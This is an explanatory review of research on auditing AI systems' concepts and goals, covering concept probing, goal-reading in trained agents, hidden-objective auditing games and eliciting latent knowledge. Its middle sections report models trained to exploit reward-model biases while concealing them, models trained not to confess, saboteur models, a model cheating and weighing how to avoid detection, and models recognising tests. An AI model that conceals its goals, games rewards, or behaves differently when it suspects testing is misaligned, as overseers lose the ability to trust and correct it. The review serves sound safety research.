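Some models counted "words" as vehicles and as clothing. They also classed several vegetables as fruit and items from other categories as weapons. People call words vehicles only as a metaphor, but some of the other answers may be defensible, since botanists count cucumbers as fruit and people can use many tools as weapons. Rane and colleagues also showed that such mismatches can lead to problematic behaviour.

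This is a reason for audits to include absurd cases as well as near misses. In the running example, an auditor would naturally test the system's concept of a human on mannequins, chimpanzees and digital imitations, but might never think to test it on a company or a novel. If the concept included either, the system could meet its goal even if no people were left.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

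Asking a system to explain a concept takes less work than testing the system on hundreds of cases. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied when an explanation is good evidence that the system has the concept.

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A keystone for people is sure to work for an AI system only if the system's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. If they aren't, the system can pass the exam without understanding the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues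 call potemkin understanding.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they were worse at applying the concepts they had defined. When deciding whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

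In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it fit the concept. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, and their rates ranged from under 2% for one model to 32% for another. A concept that a system applies so inconsistently may have no fixed boundary for an auditor to find.

These models are now well behind the best ones, so the error rates are out of date. The argument about keystones still applies, and the twenty tests in the earlier example have the same weakness. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models that passed did only slightly better on further questions. A few extra ordinary questions may therefore add little to an audit.

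### Chess without human games

Nearly all the models so far learned from text or pictures that people made, so they may have copied people's concepts. A better test would use a system that performs well without learning from examples of what people do.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random parameters and no human games. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests moves, and its search algorithm uses those estimates to look ahead. It plays far better than any person.

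In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a player has a fork (an attack on two pieces at once).

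They then trained probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, using positions from a database of 100,000 games that AlphaZero never trained on. They repeated this at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training to see when and where each concept appeared.

A probe can succeed because the answer is easy to read from the board. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which lists the pieces and their squares. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything. Many concepts were easier to predict from inside the network than from the input, and became easier to predict as training went on. The network had therefore partly computed these concepts, and its architecture alone can't explain the result.

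In a second training run, AlphaZero learned the concepts in a very similar order. The researchers also tried to use the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total value of the pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero's choice of openings did not just repeat the history of human play, though, so it seems to have learned many of the same concepts in a partly different way.

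AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, so their presence in it is stronger evidence than agreement among models trained on human text. The most likely explanation is that the game itself makes these concepts useful to any good player, which is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. It is also encouraging that a system can be much better than people at a task and still share many of their concepts for it.

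Chess is an easy case for shared concepts, however, because people invented the game, AlphaZero received the board already divided into pieces and squares, and it had the same aim as human players. A system that has to find its own objects in raw sensor data and has a different aim starts with less in common with people.

McGrath and colleagues' probes also test only for concepts that people already have, and other researchers later found concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters lacked. The probes were often somewhat inaccurate, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may not use the concepts the probes found.

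### Comparisons with brains

Other researchers compare networks with brain activity. They usually give the same story to a person in a scanner and to a language model, then fit a linear formula that predicts the scan from the model's activations. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that brains and models may share abstract structure. Several studies found that larger models predicted the scans better, but one found that this advantage shrank or reversed after accounting for the extra activations that larger models give the formula.

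*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. These networks processed recordings from six people watching three hours of a television comedy. The networks agreed with one another, but their neighbour overlap with vision and language models was only modestly higher than when the researchers shifted the recordings out of sync with the programme.

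Du and colleagues found that the dimensions behind their models' choices correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. This supports the view that people and models divide up everyday objects in related ways. But such a correlation, like an overall similarity score, doesn't show where a concept's boundary lies.

### From objects to justice

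Language models match people better on some aspects of a concept than on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. Agreement was strongest for properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, weaker for sensory properties, and weakest for properties related to movement. A model can therefore group roses with other flowers, as people do, but still represent smelling or picking one differently.

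Abstract words raise a different problem because they name things nobody can point to, such as justice. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", someone might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into broad types, such as sensory, emotional and social, and checked whether 21 language models produced the same mix for each word.

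The models did not match people closely. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second, while two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

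The models did much better when the researchers asked directly. In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on two smaller models and found features that tracked many of these properties. The models seem to have much of the information but don't produce it as people do.

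Neither task shows whether a model and a person would call the same verdict unjust. Two judges could associate justice with quite different things and still agree about nearly every case, or share the same associations and disagree about the hard cases. For an audit, it would be more useful to have people and models classify a wide range of cases, including strange ones, as Rane and colleagues did for vehicles and fruit.

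### Would a very different agent have a concept of honesty?

A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* argued that "dishonest" includes a judgment, and that "pest", "contamination" and "flourishing" do too. A biologist can describe a beetle completely without deciding whether it is a pest, because that depends on whether somebody wants the crop it eats. A system whose goals don't involve crops could group beetles by their anatomy and never need the category "pest", unless it had to predict what farmers would do.

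Language models learn to predict human writing, which includes predicting when people will call an insect a pest or a statement dishonest. Some version of these concepts would help them do that. Experiments by Wynn and colleagues fit this, because simple agents learned human moral ratings with help from language models' judgments of how similar two actions are. But a concept of what people call honest may match their usage closely in familiar cases and give no clear answer in new ones, such as one AI system dealing with another.

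There is hardly any evidence on whether a system that learned without human data would form the same concepts as people. AlphaZero provides little evidence because king safety helps any player to win. Players also call moves elegant or unsporting, and self-play gives a network no obvious reason to learn those categories. Honesty might be more useful than elegance, since agents that depend on one another's messages need to know which messages to trust. They might therefore form a concept of reliable communication, but, as the ant trap example suggests, a much more powerful agent might not apply it to its dealings with people.

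Researchers could test whether AI systems form a concept of deception by training agents from scratch on tasks where they can cooperate, compete and send messages, then probing them for the concept. They would need to vary how evenly matched the agents were in ability. If the concept appeared only among equals, that would be a reason to be cautious about relying on it in a superintelligence, which might have no equals.

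*A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI system might share none of people's reflective concepts, roughly those that depend on how a mind thinks about itself. It also mentions another alignment writer, Charlie Steiner, who worries that a system might have too many concepts for human values. An auditor would then find something like honesty, but also dozens of slightly different versions of it, and would have to work out which one the goal pointer refers to.

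### Which referents an auditor can expect to share

How much an auditor can assume depends on both the concept and the system's training.

| Kind of referent | System trained mainly on human data | System trained mainly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday kinds, such as "dog" or "human" | Probably shared in ordinary cases | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Concepts that help with a task people also do, such as "king safety" | Probably shared | Often shared in chess, largely untested elsewhere |
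| Abstract concepts, such as "justice" | Partly shared, with different associations | Unknown |
| Concepts that include a judgment, such as "honesty" or "pest" | Probably able to predict people's usage in familiar cases | No good reason to assume it |

If the system in the running example learned mainly from human text and pictures, "human" is a sensible first guess for a concept that becomes active whenever people appear. The auditor can then use most of the tests to look for cases where the guess is wrong. If the goal were to be honest with people, the auditor would also have to find out which of several versions of honesty the system had. If the system had learned mostly from its own sensors, the auditor should first check whether it had the concept at all.

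## What has it taken to read goals in trained networks?

An auditor who shares all of a system's concepts still has to find out which of them the system is pursuing. In the simplified picture, a single slot holds the answer. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain anything like that slot, and those who have looked for goals in them have mostly found something messier.

### A general search or many habits

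Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search assumes that a capable system contains a general planner with a replaceable goal. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said this was probably false of the systems that matter, by which he mostly meant large pretrained models fine-tuned on human feedback. Such a model might consider ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but Shah thought most of its work would go into generating those plans. Replacing the test for "best" would not change how the model generates them.

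Much of the argument was about A* search, a standard method for finding routes. A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and explores the routes with the lowest total first. The estimate is called a heuristic, and a good one makes the search much faster. Shah argued that heuristics are specific to a goal, so an engineer who changed the goal would also have to change the heuristics, and would have no clear way to do so. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints. For example, a maze is easy to solve if you ignore its walls, and the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful estimate of the distance between them in the real maze.

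Another reader gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is ahead and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The search would still run, but a program built for the new goal would easily beat it. Wentworth agreed that specialised heuristics are much faster on most tasks, but replied that systems made of them would not be general intelligences, and he expects general intelligences to pose most of the existential risk.

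Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would work, because people already take on many kinds of jobs and figure out how to do them, even if they mostly act on habit. A planner of this kind calls itself on subproblems, so Wentworth would replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah agreed that a trained network could work like this but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

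If Wentworth is right, an auditor has a definite place to look, but must distinguish the system's main goal from the smaller tasks that the same machinery handles. If Shah is right, there may be no single place to look, and the system's "goal" may just be what many habits tend to bring about. One reader pointed out that detecting a wrong goal would be valuable even if nobody could replace it, since developers could restart training and try to steer it toward a different goal.

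### Goals in small agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, a mistake much like the coin-collecting agent's. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, Mini and colleagues could predict the choice 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The network seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

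About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly map onto the maze. The researchers picked out 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced those channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

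The researchers could spot the channels because they knew what they were looking for. They located only the cheese goal and did not find what drew the network to the corner. An auditor who stopped after finding the cheese channels and confirming that they affected behaviour would have approved a network that often ignores the cheese.

The evidence of planning is better in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get one stuck. The agent had no built-in planner or world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected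 paths from boxes to targets, which the agent extended from both ends and revised when a route didn't work. Editing these internal plans changed what the agent did. But the goal in Sokoban is always the same, so the experiment can't show whether the search would work for a different one.

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to retarget an agent with many different tasks. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Probes on its activations predicted its likely next goals accurately, but so did probes given only the agent's observations, because the sensible next task is often obvious from the surroundings and the inventory. Pushing the activations in the directions found with the probes did not make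 the agent pursue other goals.

The researchers had more success with the weights. They retrained copies of the agent with a reward only for one task, such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, made the original about as good at the new task as the retrained copy. They interpret this as strengthening a reflex, so that an agent that sees coal becomes more likely to gather it. They found no long-range planning that they could redirect to a new target, and no common set of weights that they could change to give the agent an arbitrary goal.

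This fits Shah's picture better than Wentworth's, although reflexes may be enough for a small agent in this game but not for a more capable system. It also gives some reason to doubt that reading a goal would be easier than replacing one, because the researchers could make the Craftax agent hunt cows without finding an internal record of what it had been trying to do before.

### The next step in a language model's task

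Language models carry readable information about what they are about to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes recovered an agent's position, the location of its goal and several planned moves. The agent's activations held more of the long-range plan before it reasoned in text, and afterwards they mainly encoded the next action.

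Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found where one model keeps its next sub-goal. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information forward from earlier text. The researchers searched for a small set of heads whose output, copied from the model's run on a C++ task into its run on a Python task, would make it start the C++ task's operation in Python. They switched languages so that a head that merely stored the next few characters of code would fail the test.

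Researchers found 122 such heads. They added the heads' combined output to a separate run of the same model, asked what operation was under way, and got a description in English. The description matched the next step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time by the indentation, three tokens (words or parts of words) before the code for the step began. In another experiment, they gave a broader set of 250 heads the description of a different task, and gave the rest of the model the original. The model then carried out the different task's step about 94% of the time.

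This resembles the pointer in the simplified picture, and it is retargetable, but it doesn't stay in a slot. The model seems to reread its instructions repeatedly, compare them with the code so far, and work out what is left to do. So if the system that works to keep at least one human alive were built like this, an auditor who read its activations at one moment might find "close the valve" and nothing about humans.

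The goals in these tasks were also written in the prompt. A goal trained into the weights is harder to find. Sen Sharma and colleagues used the same heads on 39 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that the prompt showed only through examples. They could read out the rule 36% of the time on average.

### The hidden-objective game

To test whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and other teams investigate it without being told the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden goal in a game Anthropic ran in 2025.

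*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained in two stages. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 quirks that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these quirks and conceal that it was doing so.

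To win, the auditor has to discover that the model knows about these biases and exploits them. That single motive explains dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, and noticing one of the habits is not enough. Earlier successes relied on access to the training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Those auditors could find the documents that had planted the goal, so they had not read it from the network alone.

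Human teams can play only once, since they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

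A sparse autoencoder helped these agents only if its training data included the documents about the fictional study. It may therefore have been an indirect way of searching those documents, which would be little use for finding a goal that no document describes.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A test with only one hidden objective is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

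An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used another AI model to write a wide range of opening texts, which the model under investigation then continued without the usual chat format.

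Tools that read or alter activations were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. A method that steered models towards honesty cut overall success to 22%, largely because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

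The agent often failed to use even good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features in it for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to think of the right hypothesis among many possibilities. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best available now, would probably do better. However, the models may be unusually easy to investigate, because training that adds one narrow behaviour tends to leave a small and readable trace.

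### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders give an auditor a list of features to interpret, whereas newer methods produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

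The oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express doubt. An oracle might also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, without learning anything about how the model interpreted it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as one reason the method is hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out such reconstruction by using models that had learned facts about fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the text alone couldn't reveal their favourite food. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

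A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together and measure

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

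Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers now start both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise drift from normal language. They also checked that the text had some connection to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making similar changes throughout, then used the difference to adjust the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

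With these readouts, an agent could also win the hidden-objective game without access to the training data. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with the readouts succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the readouts, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's own training data did not include the invented documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the model that had learned from them.

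Reward models appeared in readouts from just before the middle of the network, but only particular quirks appeared in those from two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who didn't know which layer to read could easily have missed the motive.

| Target | Auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective model | Human teams | 3 of 4 |
| Hidden-objective model | One agent with training data and interpretability tools | 13% |
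| Hidden-objective model | Many such agents, pooling their findings | 42% |
| Hidden-objective model | Agent with plain-language readouts, no training data | 12–15% |
| AuditBench models | Agent with chat only, ten guesses | 35.5% |
| AuditBench models | Agent with the best additional tool, ten guesses | 58.0% |

The rows don't form a ranking of methods, because the agents ran on different AI models and the rules for winning differed.

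### Every planted goal had a name

In all these tests, researchers described the goal or behaviour in ordinary language before training a model to have it. The auditors also wrote their guesses in ordinary language, and a grader compared them with the original descriptions. So the success rates only show how hard an audit is when people and the system share the relevant concepts.

Even with that advantage, the audits often failed. The earlier estimate of twenty tests assumed that the auditor had found the pointer and had a list of candidates to check it against. These auditors had no pointer and had to think of the candidates themselves, so shared concepts helped mainly with the easier part of the work.

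The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking. If every test model has a planted behaviour, the auditors' success rate doesn't measure how often they would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Internal evidence in 2026 model assessments

Anthropic used plain-language readouts in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The readouts were most informative about whether a model believed it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, they showed signs of that belief in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals if the model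 suspects it is being tested. Researchers auditing Opus 4.6 also reran nine alignment evaluations while suppressing its internal representation of being tested.

In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the readouts suggested it was thinking about how to avoid detection. That is a motive for only one episode, and none of these findings amounts to reading a model's lasting goal and approving it.

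Anthropic treats the readouts as a source of hypotheses. The readouts sometimes contain invented details, including phrases that were never in the conversation, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They also worry that a model may contain information it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor.

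Anthropic has tested its whole pre-release audit on models with a known problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an automated agent a set of models that included three trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarm about the others. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the auditors could catch them by watching what they did.

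## Can a concept match and the goal still be wrong?

Suppose an audit goes much better than these did. The auditor finds the pointer in the system meant to keep at least one human alive, tests the concept it picks out on hundreds of cases, and agrees with the result every time. The system could still have the wrong goal. It might be working to make its overseers judge that a human is alive, which has the same result only as long as nothing fools them. A system that predicts people well probably has both concepts, because it needs to predict both what happens and what people will believe about it.

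### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this as a central open problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor in the system takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the footage. A plan that stops a thief could produce the same footage as one that lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

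The predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to forecast that footage correctly. Researchers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it also answers correctly about harder ones.

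Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator describes in human terms what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and reports that. They agree on every scene that people label correctly, and disagree when the thief's picture is convincing. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, training favours the simulator. For example, if a trick fools people in 50 of 10,000 training scenes, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,950.

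The same problem arises with the concept in a goal slot, which could be "the diamond is in the vault" or "a person would judge that the diamond is in the vault". An auditor who labels cases by judging them can't tell which one it is, no matter how many cases they label.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can fail to produce an honest agent even when the agent and its developers share concepts, in the sense that they describe the world with the same variables. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the people or programs evaluating its answers. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, provided they would make some elsewhere and the training method has no preference among equally capable agents. If the evaluators do make mistakes during training and the agent can learn their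 pattern, every fully capable agent ends up simulating them. The proof doesn't show how often training would go wrong when the feedback is correct.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes one way training might favour the right concept anyway. People's feedback could be too noisy for a system to learn exactly how they produce it, so a concept of human values that the system already has might be the easiest good fit. But the feedback must also be good enough to lead to that concept, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. A reader objected that a good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and that one of these would probably fit the feedback better. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically why he had put the chance of success at only 10–20%.

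### Cases where the judge is wrong

An auditor needs cases that people would misjudge, and a way to know the truth in those cases. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. One such case can distinguish "the diamond is there" from "an ordinary observer would think the diamond is there".

This test would not rule out other near-duplicates. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them that the observer overlooks. A reporter that predicts what somebody would conclude after checking all hundred would still be right. It would fail only if an attack relied on something that nobody knows. AI assistants could help people learn more and stage harder cases, but for every better-informed judge there is another near-duplicate, which is what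 that judge would conclude. Teaching people everything the system knows might also take far more computation than training the system did.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to favour the translator because of how it works. They found a possible failure for each.

| What training rewards | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The translator doesn't need a copy of human reasoning | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor's model grows |
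| Speed | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Human reasoning may be quick to simulate in the training scenes |
| Using only early steps of the forecast | The predictor works out the theft before the final footage | A thief may tamper with the camera first, which settles what people will believe before the theft |
| Consistency across scenes | The simulator treats each scene separately | A simulator could also predict which answers will look consistent |

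These cases are hypothetical. The researchers reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that still works for systems much more capable than people. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. Many of the more optimistic researchers expect ordinary training to produce honest answers, or expect interpretability to help where training doesn't.

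ARC's later *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for new ideas, describes pairs of worlds with identical footage but with the diamond missing from one. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, because it predicts what people would conclude from the footage. An auditor could run the system on such a pair and see whether the concept in the goal slot responds differently. If it does, the concept isn't just a prediction of that kind, though it might be responding to the thief's equipment rather than the missing diamond.

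ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for unusual internal reasons behind a familiar prediction. Suppose a predictor normally forecasts a visible diamond because the diamond stays put. If it now makes the same forecast through a different internal process, someone should investigate. They could investigate without understanding the new process, but they would have to determine whether it reflected tampering or was new but harmless.

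*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, then asking it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would give. The model would have to extrapolate beyond every evaluator used in training, and it might learn to predict an evaluator who is harder to fool than those but still not ideal.

An auditor therefore needs at least one staged case for each kind of deception they want to rule out. Staging a case takes much more work than labelling another photograph, because someone has to invent the trick, carry it out or simulate it, and reliably record what happened.

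### Too many versions of human values

Charlie Steiner worries that there are too many concepts of human values, which would be a problem even if no one is fooled. *Take 4* explains that people have several ways of talking about one another, suited to different contexts, and more than one of them includes something called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, Steiner thinks most of the others probably are too, and they may form a continuum. Wentworth expects natural concepts to be fairly well separated, but he called this non-obvious and had not yet written out the argument.

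Someone else in the debate compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. For a circular track one kilometre across, 22/7 gives a length about 1.3 metres too long, while 355/113 is off by about a quarter of a millimetre. Which fraction is better depends on how much precision someone needs and how much they value simplicity. Similarly, two concepts of well-being could give the same answers in ordinary life and differ only when a system reorganises a whole society around one of them.

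*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others, so most learning systems should favour the same ones. It tentatively guesses that these systems would learn a minimal concept of what good versions of human values have in common. A reader objected that this concept is still not what people wanted the system to pursue. The author thought pursuing it would be existentially safe, but gave no argument.

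At best, four more yes-or-no tests can tell sixteen versions apart. Finding cases where the versions differ is harder, and someone also has to decide which version people want. That may mean settling moral disagreements that the audit was never meant to settle.

Christiano and colleagues would avoid much of this by asking only about plain facts, such as whether people are alive and healthy. They hope that people who stay safe and keep control can leave harder questions to their future selves. A system wouldn't need to classify borderline cases correctly, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

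They would also ask how things came about. If an AI system assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is a strawberry, but they can more easily agree that it didn't come from a plant that grew from an earlier plant's seed. In the running example, an auditor could check whether the slot's concept requires that a person was born and went on living, or only that something now resembles one. This adds a test for each step in the history, but it might still miss slow manipulation, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge could lead people astray without anything looking obviously wrong.

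### Concepts that are still vague

A system may also have the right concept but too vague a version of it. Training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires. One alignment researcher compares this to an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist probably cares about something real, such as whether animals matter morally, but the word "soul" doesn't identify it clearly.

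Similarly, if a system has never had to distinguish people from digital imitations, its concept of "human" may not clearly include or exclude the imitations. If engineers pointed its planner at that concept, the system might behave well for a while, but as it learned finer distinctions, the pointer could come to refer to any of several more precise concepts. The same researcher suggests including the intended goal in training from the start, so that training makes the relevant concept more precise as the system becomes more capable. But developers would then need a precise statement of the goal, and a poor one could do harm.

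An auditor can look for vagueness by repeating each borderline case with small changes in wording, lighting or context. If the result keeps changing, the auditor should record the case as "undecided". Ten variations of each of fifty borderline cases would add 500 tests. These would show where the concept is vague now, but not how the system will eventually decide those cases.

### When 99.9% agreement isn't enough

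High average agreement is weak evidence of agreement on the cases a planner will choose, because a planner picks the highest-scoring option. In an invented example, a system scores plans from 0 to 100 by how well off they leave people. For 99.9% of plans, its score equals the true one, which is spread evenly from 0 to 90. The other 0.1% replace people with digital imitations that never fall ill. The system's concept of people includes the imitations, so it gives these plans 100, but their true score is 0.

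If the system picks the best of *n* randomly generated plans, the chance that it picks one of the exceptions is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The average true score of its choice is 0.999^*n* × 90*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing an exception | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 45 |
| 10 | 1% | 81 |
| 100 | 10% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01 |

A little optimisation helps people a lot, but much more is disastrous, even though the concept hasn't changed. An auditor checking 300 random plans would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the system compared a million plans, keeping the risk at 1% would require exceptions to be rarer than about one in 100 million, far too rare to confirm by random sampling.

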